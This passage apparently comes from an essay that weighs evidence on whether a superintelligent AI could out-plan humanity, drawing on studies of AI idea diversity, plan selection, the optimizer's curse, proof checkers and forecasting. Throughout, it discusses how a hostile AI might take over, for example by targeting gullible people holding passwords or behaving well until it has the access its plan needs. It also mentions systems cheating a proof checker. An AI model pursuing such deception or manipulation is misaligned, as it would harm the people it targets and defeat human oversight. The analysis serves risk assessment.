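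Their evidence about human leaders comes from Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The table gives each group's average cognitive score in standard deviations above the average for all men tested. If scores follow a bell curve, a score one standard deviation above average is higher than about 84% of scores, and a score three above is higher than about 99.9%.

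| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

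Barak and Edelman think that AI's main advantage will be processing a lot of information quickly, and that scores like these roughly measure the same skill in people. If that skill were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But the average chief executive of a large company scores lower than the average doctor, and earns three times as much. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would pay so much and still not hire cleverer chief executives if they would do better.

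I don't find this evidence very convincing. The scores reflect who gets a job, not how much intelligence helps once they have it. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, but voters and company boards do not select leaders that way. The executives' scores also rise with company size, from +0.4 to +0.85, whereas one would expect them to fall if intelligence mattered less in larger and more complicated organisations. And as with the correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking, differences between people may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. An AI system might, for example, read every message a company sends, which is more than a chief executive has time to read.

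The division between short-term and long-term jobs is also rather rough. One reader of the essay objects that scientists can follow very long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before it was clear that the approach would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many politicians, on the other hand, think mostly about the next election. Another reader points out that an AI system would only have to find one area where deep strategy gave it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such area.

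Their other argument, which does not depend on the Swedish scores, is that a hostile AI system would face people with powerful short-term AI tools of their own, rather than people as they are today. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The second firm could have most of the benefits of AI without letting it set the strategy. Similarly, people could use AI tools to make important computer systems much harder to hack.

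But the hostile system could use the same tools. Both firms would then have excellent engineers, and the one that made decisions faster or took more risks might win. The tools would also have to keep serving their users. Barak and Edelman expect this to be manageable because a tool built for short tasks has no long-term goals. They admit that training might produce such goals by accident, but think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term planner exactly the right goals.

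Good AI tools would help human defenders, but whether they would help enough depends on who has them and whether anyone has used them before they are needed.

### Power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors could not, although their biology is much the same. The difference is mostly knowledge and technology, which now include AI. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

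Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they argue that a capable system does not have to become a powerful one, since people can decide what it has access to. They would concentrate on preventing capable systems from gaining power. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on this too early and concentrate on making sure that powerful systems have good goals.

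They also doubt that extra capability would be as useful as people expect. In chess, humans lose to computers largely because they are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks are like this. Many tasks involve a lot of chance, which no amount of skill can remove, and trained people may already be close to the best possible performance. They make two predictions:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are particularly confident about teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
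- AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Researchers have since tested AI systems on forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the wording leaves some room for argument about the results. It is unclear how large an advantage AI would have to gain from well-known minor human weaknesses, such as impatience and overconfidence, before it counted as meaningful.

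The reference to self-interest matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an earlier study in which some participants could be persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity. They don't think this shows much about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, since people often give to charity anyway.

Adam Elkus makes a related argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the way information turns out to be wrong, equipment breaks and people get in the way. Elkus complains that in stories about AI takeover, only the humans face friction. His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin controlled a large army and intelligence service, but he planned almost alone and depended on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI system without a body would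 also have to work through people, and some of them would lie to it, cheat it or misunderstand their instructions. Elkus notes that Uber and Lyft drivers have already colluded to trick the software that sets their prices.

Even so, he says none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. Friction has not always stopped human conquerors. The Spanish won in Mexico even though they could not read the minds of their local allies.

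Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions could likewise come true without making people safe. A hostile system could look for the most gullible person with the right password instead of trying to persuade a team of trained forecasters. It would not have to convince that person to knowingly act against their own interests, because victims of fraud usually believe they are about to benefit. Even a system no more persuasive than a good human fraudster could talk to a million people at once.

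The more basic reply is that people may give AI the power themselves. In the discussion of Heninger's pinball essay, one commenter argued that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. Another answered that people who are not worried about AI are trying to give it "as many stones as they can". Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is why people should limit what AI systems have access to, and they expect companies to do so because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That may be right in ordinary business, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has the access its plan requires. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where handing over power could have especially serious consequences.

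### Limits on any mind and limits on present systems

Chaos, missing information and calculations that would take thousands of years limit any mind, however intelligent. Objections based on these limits are therefore the most durable, but the limits also apply to people, so they do not show whether AI or humans would win. A LessWrong commenter on the pinball essay writes that "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". A pinball player who never got tired or distracted would win nearly every competition, even without being able to predict a thirteenth bounce.

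It is less clear how general Barak and Edelman's argument is. If the world is too unpredictable for elaborate strategies to work, they won't work for a superintelligence either. But nobody knows how close human leaders are to the best possible strategy. They might be nearly there, or they might be like the strongest Go players before AlphaGo, who did not know how much better Go could be played.

Barak and Edelman also make a point that applies only to AI training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, most attempts may fail before the system learns anything useful. If each step had a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a 10-step task would succeed about 35% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try again, which is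 rarely possible in the real world.

This makes it difficult to train long-term planners, but better methods could reduce the difficulty. For example, developers can reward progress along the way, or train a system on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to longer ones. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. It has since become a standard part of training language models, especially for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

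The human head start in power is not a limit on what minds can do, since people could lose some of it by giving AI systems more access, even if the systems never became more intelligent.

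## Whether AI systems produce many different plans

Diaz's argument needs an AI system that can produce millions of plans, most of them different from each other and at least a few different from anything people had thought of. Researchers have tested AI systems on less dangerous tasks: listing unrelated words, writing metaphors, inventing products for students and proposing scientific research. Some of these tests measure originality, or how unusual a single answer is, while others measure variety, or how much the answers in a set differ from each other. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by giving the same unusual answer repeatedly.

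### Ten unrelated words

Researchers have given very large numbers of people the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns. "Cat, treaty, gravel" would be a better start than "cat, dog, hamster", whose words have similar meanings.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared language models with 100,000 people. Some models beat the average person, but highly creative people beat even the best models by a wide margin. The researchers call this a ceiling that models have yet to pass. They first posted the paper in May 2024 and last revised it in July 2025, so their findings apply to models that are now old.

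Dawei Wang and Haipeng Shen of the University of Hong Kong's business school published a newer comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), they collected lists from 10,000 people and 200,000 responses from AI systems, and both groups averaged about 79 out of 100. The people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, while the AI scores ranged from 70 to 85. In a random sample of 1,000 words from each group, the people had used 577 different words and the AI systems 181. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same study and reports that people scored slightly higher on average. It also cites another study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

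The narrow range of AI scores weakens Diaz's premise, because a planner can throw away its worst ideas and would care mainly about its best. But the test rewards novelty alone, as Nakajima and colleagues showed with their random lists, so a person who scores 95 may just be willing to write down odd words, which would be little help in getting twenty hikers across a river.

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred left

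The best-known result on variety comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They expected most to be weak but hoped to find a few good ones. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

To remove duplicates, Si and colleagues used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two texts x and y depends on the angle between their arrows:

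cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. After reading some pairs of ideas, Si and colleagues counted any two with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. Removing the duplicates left about 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200 per topic.

Two ideas picked at random could still differ most of the time. If a model had 200 ideas and produced each equally often, two random picks would match only one time in 200, and someone who read ten would probably see no repeats. The shortage shows up only in large samples, and Diaz's argument needs variety at that scale.

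Expert reviewers, who did not know the source of each idea, rated the model's individual ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, although that advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. The count of 200 depends on the threshold and comes from one 2024 model given one kind of prompt.

### Products for students

In 2021, before language models were in wide use, 50 MBA students in the United States competed to invent products that college students could buy for $50 or less. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same task. They showed 200 of the students' ideas and 200 of GPT-4's to college-age Americans and asked how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% for GPT-4's, or 49% when GPT-4's prompt included examples of good ideas. GPT-4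 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.41 for GPT-4 without examples and 0.22 for the students. Terwiesch and colleagues then had a language model rewrite all 400 ideas, in case the students had just used more varied wording, and at least 80% of the gap remained. They also found that AI ideas were more alike in data from three other studies, though the gap was small in the oldest, which used GPT-3 (0.19, against 0.17 for people).

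Some of the ideas GPT-4 missed had little value. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it. The students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas that scored above the median on both purchase intent and novelty. A wider search would matter more to an attacker if the neglected ideas were as good as the popular ones, but most of the neglected ideas here were worse.

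Comparing one model with 50 people is right for Diaz's argument, because a system planning against humanity would face many people who had each thought of different dangers. The comparison would be unfair if the question were whether GPT-4 is more inventive than a typical student.

### Research proposals

A research proposal is closer to a plan than a list of words is, since it describes a goal and how to reach it. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one, gave the titles and abstracts of those papers to nine language models, and asked each model for a new idea.

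They sorted the human papers and the models' ideas into seven kinds of reason for doing the research and seven kinds of method. The main reason was to connect separate bodies of work in 12.1% of the human papers and in 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human papers and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

Chen and colleagues also calculated normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of ideas is spread over the categories. If p is the share of ideas in a category, then for seven categories:

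H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ p log₂ p

H is 0 if all the ideas fall into the same category and 1 if they are spread equally across the categories. For the reasons, the human papers scored 0.926 and the models scored between 0.550 and 0.758. For the methods, the human papers scored 0.920 and the models scored between 0.723 and 0.879.

The task may explain part of this difference. The models had instructions to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages proposals that combine those papers. The human researchers had also run experiments, talked to colleagues and read much more.

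In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents based on six language models search the literature of four research areas and write more than 90,000 proposals. The literature ran to the end of 2025 and included between 30,000 and 95,000 papers in each area. They compared the proposals with the papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as often as the papers matched each other. When Zhong and colleagues made some sets of proposals up to 17 times larger, the match rate rose slowly and then levelled off.

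A low match with human work might mean that the agents had ideas people do not have, which is what Diaz fears. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The reviewers scored how likely each one was to succeed, and the scores were converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The agents' proposals scored 15 points lower than the human papers among those that matched each other, and 26 points lower among those with no counterpart. The less familiar proposals therefore looked weaker on average, although the human papers had the advantage of describing completed work.

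An attacker needs only one good plan, so averages may be the wrong measure. One proposal by an agent had no human counterpart, but a reviewer mistook it for a human paper and gave it 75 out of 100 overall. Although the reviewers disliked most of the unfamiliar proposals, there could still be a very good one among thousands.

### The Artificial Hivemind

If one model repeats itself, an attacker could use several, but this would help less if they all gave similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that they do. The researchers collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for brainstorming, and sampled answers to some of them from many models. For 79% of the requests they tested, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different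 models on average. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers described the results as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) disputed this. Its main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to different requests. Such pairs have a median similarity of only about 0.11, because a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup share no topic, vocabulary or format. Two metaphors about time share all three, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a pickpocket.

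Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, so a score above 0.8 is poor evidence that two answers contain the same idea. This doesn't fully explain the high scores in the original study, however, because its pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

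If a thousand people wrote a metaphor about time, many would presumably also choose a river, but neither study made that comparison. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their random pairs are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence fails to establish the hivemind, not that they have shown it is unreal.

The two groups also read the metaphors differently. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, which made weavers less common than sculptors and pickpockets. In a set of the original study's answers, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers therefore had one very common idea and a long tail of rare ones, rather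 than two clusters.

The finding is less reassuring than it first appears because the model also gives rare answers. A user who asks once will probably get a river, but someone who asks thousands of times, or asks for something unusual, can get the pickpocket.

Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In a test that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between the answers of different companies' models (one minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had collected, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model to each prompt and did not compare the models with humans, and some of the change could come from a shared writing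 style.

### What raises variety

All of these tests measure what models do with particular prompts, and different prompts can change the result considerably. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to increase variety on the student product task. The table shows one minus the average similarity, so higher scores mean more variety.

| Source of 100 product ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
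| Four models from different companies, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o at the lowest randomness setting | 0.618 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |

GPT-4 Turbo closed about nine-tenths of the gap in variety between GPT-4 and the students. Mixing ideas from four models did slightly better, and the difference from the students was then not statistically significant. But newer models did not always produce more varied ideas, and o3-mini's were the least varied because it kept proposing desk organisers.

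Generating more ideas also helped. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered more of the range of the students' ideas, without levelling off, though they still rarely reached some parts of it. This result is more favourable to Diaz's premise than the research proposals were, perhaps because a product idea is quite general, whereas Zhong and colleagues were looking for particular scientific approaches.

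More surprisingly, variety fell sharply when Terwiesch and colleagues started a fresh session for every idea. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) offer an explanation in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. People know different things, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places when inventing a fitness product. A language model pools the knowledge of millions of people, and each new session starts from much the same place. Within a session, later ideas also tend to resemble earlier ones, which Deng and colleagues call fixation. If the first idea is a device that tracks progress, the next nine are likely to track progress too.

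They tried a remedy for each problem:

- To make sessions start from different places, they told the model to answer as a particular ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba. This made the sessions differ more from each other, but it made fixation worse, since every idea in a session then came from the Zumba student.
- To reduce fixation, they had the model write short titles first, revise them to be more different, and only then expand them into full ideas.

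With both remedies together, GPT-4o's fitness ideas were more varied than people's. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Deng and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were by sorting them into categories by meaning. They did not use embeddings, because they think embeddings exaggerate the gap between people and models. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, since they used different words. A model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, partly because both had sensors and an app. Sorting by meaning seems better, though someone could reasonably count the kettlebell and the jump rope as versions of one idea.

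Zhong and colleagues found that assigning topics to AI agents made their ideas much more varied. In the field of machine learning systems, agents running on the model K2 Horizon scored 49 out of 100 for variety when they chose their own subjects, and 83 when each received a topic. When later agents could also read the earlier agents' proposals, the score was just under 85. The human papers scored 85, and no set of proposals quite reached the human level. Although this last set was almost as varied as the human papers, its ideas rarely matched theirs.

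Developers could also change how they train models, but nobody yet knows how much that would help. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports that answers were already very similar after the first stage of tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions. The researchers then tried to teach a small model new metaphors. After one training example that compared time to a sandwich, the model never used that comparison, and it still chose a river in 48% of its metaphors. It adopted food metaphors for time only after five to seven copies of the example. The researchers conclude that the preference for certain ideas comes from the earlier training on large amounts of text, and that later adjustments may not be enough to remove it.

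### From ideas to plans

Diaz's premise is weak if it means that one prompt, repeated a million times, would yield a million different plans, because the models tested would probably repeat a much smaller number. But the remedies for this repetition take little effort, and anyone who can write a prompt can use most of them, so a lack of variety gives little protection against a determined user or a capable agent.

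It is also unclear what counts as a different plan. Zhong and colleagues scored several parts of each research idea separately. With assigned topics, proposals from the model Llama 4 Scout shared a research problem with 10% of the human papers on machine learning systems, but a detailed research plan with fewer than 1%. Human papers also matched each other more often on problems (28%) than on plans (7%). If every detail counts, almost any two plans are different. But a thousand plans to rob a bank might differ in their details and all require somebody to open the vault, so one good lock would stop most of them. A defender needs to know how many different ways of getting past existing defences a set of plans contains, and none of these tests measures that.

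The tests also did not include an opponent. Nobody was trying to stop the students from selling their products, and a metaphor about time does not have to keep working after an opponent responds to it.

The results also show no clear trend across models, so they are an uncertain guide to much stronger systems such as a superintelligence. Most of the newer models in the product study produced more varied output than GPT-4, but Patel and colleagues found that models from different companies had grown more alike. In all three model families that Chen and colleagues tested, the larger of the two models gave slightly less varied reasons for doing research.

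The explanations from Deng and Fortier and their colleagues suggest that much of the repetition comes from learning to predict human text, so a system that learned differently might not repeat itself as much. AlphaGo could find move 37 because it had learned from games against itself as well as from human ones. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, where a proof can be checked. In both cases the system could search through unlikely ideas because it had a way to tell which ones were good. With a similar way to judge plans, even 200 distinct ones might be enough.

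## Whether good plans can be picked out before they are tried

A planner with a thousand plans can usually carry out only one or a few of them. If it cannot tell the good ones from the bad, having a thousand is little better than having one. The value of a large supply therefore depends on how well the planner can judge plans before trying them.

### A million plans and one choice

Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average plan. The planner cannot see true quality, so it gives each plan a rating, and its ratings have a correlation r with true quality. It then carries out the plan it rates highest.

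If the ratings also follow a bell curve and use the same scale, a plan with rating R has an average true quality of r × R. The highest of N ratings is, on average, the expected maximum of N draws from the curve, or M(N) for short. This gives a simple formula:

expected quality of the chosen plan = r × M(N)

M is about 1.54 for ten plans, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen plan at three levels of judgement.

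| Correlation r | 10 plans | 1,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 2.27 | 3.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

A planner with a million plans and poor judgement (r = 0.2) chooses a plan that scores 0.97 on average. The average is slightly higher, 1.08, for a planner with only ten plans but good judgement (r = 0.7). The million plans almost certainly include one that scores well above 4, but the first planner doesn't know which one.

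M grows very slowly with the number of plans. Going from ten plans to a million only triples it. Duplicate plans therefore do less damage than one might expect. If only 200 of a planner's 4,000 plans are distinct, M falls by about a quarter, from 3.6 to 2.7. The planner would lose slightly more if its judgement slipped from 0.7 to 0.5.

The formula still gives some cause for concern. If an AI system judged plans only as well as people do, but considered a million where people considered ten, its choice would be about three times as far above average as theirs. Diaz's large numbers are harmless only if the system judges plans poorly.

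### When large numbers matter more

The strongest reply is that the average quality of the chosen plan may be the wrong thing to calculate. When a goal is very difficult, a handful of plans may succeed while nearly all the others fail completely, so a plan could be better than most and still be worthless.

Suppose only one plan in 100,000 would work, which on the bell curve means a score above about 4.26. The planner with ten plans and good judgement has about one chance in 10,000 of having a working plan, so its judgement hardly helps. The planner with a million plans and poor judgement has about ten working plans and would choose one of them about one time in 2,500. It is now four times as likely to succeed as the better judge, although its choice is still slightly worse on average.

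Both chances are tiny, but a planner with good judgement and a million plans would choose a working one about one time in eight, so judgement is most valuable when there are many plans to choose from.

A planner that could try several plans would also do better. If the poor judge tried the hundred plans it rated highest, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise to about 2%. People often find good products this way, since a shop can stock a hundred and keep the one that sells. Each failure would be riskier for a planner acting against people, because it might reveal what the planner was doing.

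A planner could also improve its odds by discarding most of its million plans with a crude rating, then simulating the remaining thousand in detail. AlphaGo did something like this when it looked ahead from move 37, but if a plan involves people, how much simulation would raise r depends on how accurately anyone can simulate people.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, the decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related problem, which they called the optimizer's curse. When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, the result is usually worse than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

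Suppose each of the two planners' estimates is the plan's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. With r = 0.2, the estimates are spread out five times as widely as the true scores. The best-looking plan in a million would have an estimated score of about 24, far above the true score of any plan in the pile, and a true score of about 0.97. With ten plans and r = 0.7, the estimate would be about 2.2 and the true score 1.08. A planner that takes its estimates at face value becomes more overconfident as it considers more plans.

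Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates moved further. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the ranking stays the same. The planner learns that its favourite plan is mediocre, which might persuade it to wait, but it does not find a better one.

If some estimates are less reliable than others, the order of the plans does change. Estimates will usually be least reliable for plans unlike anything anyone has tried, so a careful planner would move those plans down the list. This would give it a reason to prefer familiar plans, whereas Diaz fears the unfamiliar ones. A careless planner would choose unfamiliar plans more often, and its plans would more often turn out worse than it expected.

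Simulation has the same weakness. If a simulated river is half a metre shallower than the real one at one bend, a search through a million routes will tend to pick one where the hikers cross there. Searching harder finds more good plans, but also more plans that only look good because the simulator is wrong.

### Research ideas before and after people tried them

Few experiments show how well anyone can rate AI-generated plans in advance, because somebody has to carry out the plans to check the ratings. The best evidence comes from research ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a 2024 study, in which expert reviewers rated them above human ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study.

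Each researcher chose some preferred topics and then received one idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas all proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or factual errors. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change the details of the experiments but not the method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the projects, also without knowing who had written the ideas.

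The table gives the average scores, out of 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas. The earlier "effectiveness" scores are predictions.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

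The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and those differences were statistically significant. The human ideas also ended with higher scores on all four, but those differences were not significant when each idea counted once. They were significant on every measure except novelty when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so it is better to use the more cautious result, which counts each idea once.

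The study therefore does not establish that the human ideas were better. It shows that experts overrated the AI ideas, while their predictions for the human ideas were about right on average. The optimizer's curse cannot explain the overrating, because nobody selected the ideas for their high review scores. Something about the AI ideas made them look better in writing than they were.

The scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas. An idea's scores before and after it was tried were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was negative, so the ideas that had sounded more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

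The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers could see, for instance, that an elaborate method for making a chatbot empathetic was hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed heavy use of computing power and missing comparisons with existing methods, which reviewers of the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

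Some AI ideas were unrealistically expensive to carry out. Six of them called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. But even when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell much further than the human ideas' scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may well have better ideas. The difficulty of judging an idea from its description probably depends less on the model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge with only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to a search tool did not prevent this. Nobody has tried the rewrites, so some of them might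 really have been better.

Judging ideas by trying them is much more reliable than judging them by reading, but it is slow. Trying a million ideas at 103 hours each would take one person more than 50,000 working years. AI agents could do much of this work faster, so they might become good at choosing research ideas by testing large numbers of them. A failed experiment on prompts doesn't harm or alert anyone. A plan against humanity can't be tried out as harmlessly, although a planner could test some parts separately.

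### Problems with a proof checker

In mathematics, a planner can know for certain that it has succeeded. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, and a program called Comparator checks the result.

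Epoch gave five leading models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proving another in 16 hours for $247. The other four solved none.

Epoch also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. This unreliability mainly adds expense, because the proof checker, Comparator, rejects the failed attempts and identifies the one that worked. A human strategist with three plans, only one of them good, would have no such checker and would have to guess which to use.

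By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This was quick progress on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Diaz's comparison with an image generator works fairly well in this kind of field, because a system can produce huge numbers of attempts, most of them useless, and still find something nobody had thought of.

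But most of the problems remain unsolved, so a perfect checker is not enough. The system also has to produce a correct proof, which is why variety matters more when judgement is good.

Even in mathematics, making an answer easy to check often takes a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use the term "generator–verifier gap" for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to check, such as a graph with some unusual property. They say the vast majority of open problems are not like this, because solving them means proving a general statement. A computer can check such a proof if it is written in the formal language Lean, but writing it that way sometimes takes a great deal of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 2026, its ordinary written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because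 it had to prove a deep result that the written version could cite.

The checker also has to withstand cheating. A system that looks for anything Comparator will accept might prove a slightly different statement or include the answer as an assumption. Comparator therefore compares the statement with a trusted copy, allows only the standard assumptions and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. These precautions are possible because mathematicians can write down exactly what counts as a proof.

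After Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. A plan that depends on people can't be checked formally at all. For example, nobody could write a program that determines whether a plan for winning an election will work.

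### Forecasting what people will do

For a plan that depends on people, the nearest substitute for a proof checker is a forecast of how they will respond. AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting. Researchers usually compare them with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records at predicting events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the questions concern data such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

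The institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, and that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points are reasonable.

It also examines whether the AI systems are just copying the market. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August no forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten the price it received. That includes the superforecasters, so the result may mean only that market prices are hard to beat. But a secret plan has no market price, so a planner that had learned to rely on prices would have to judge it without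 them.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters and AI bots more directly, by having them answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of ten professionals. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
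|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
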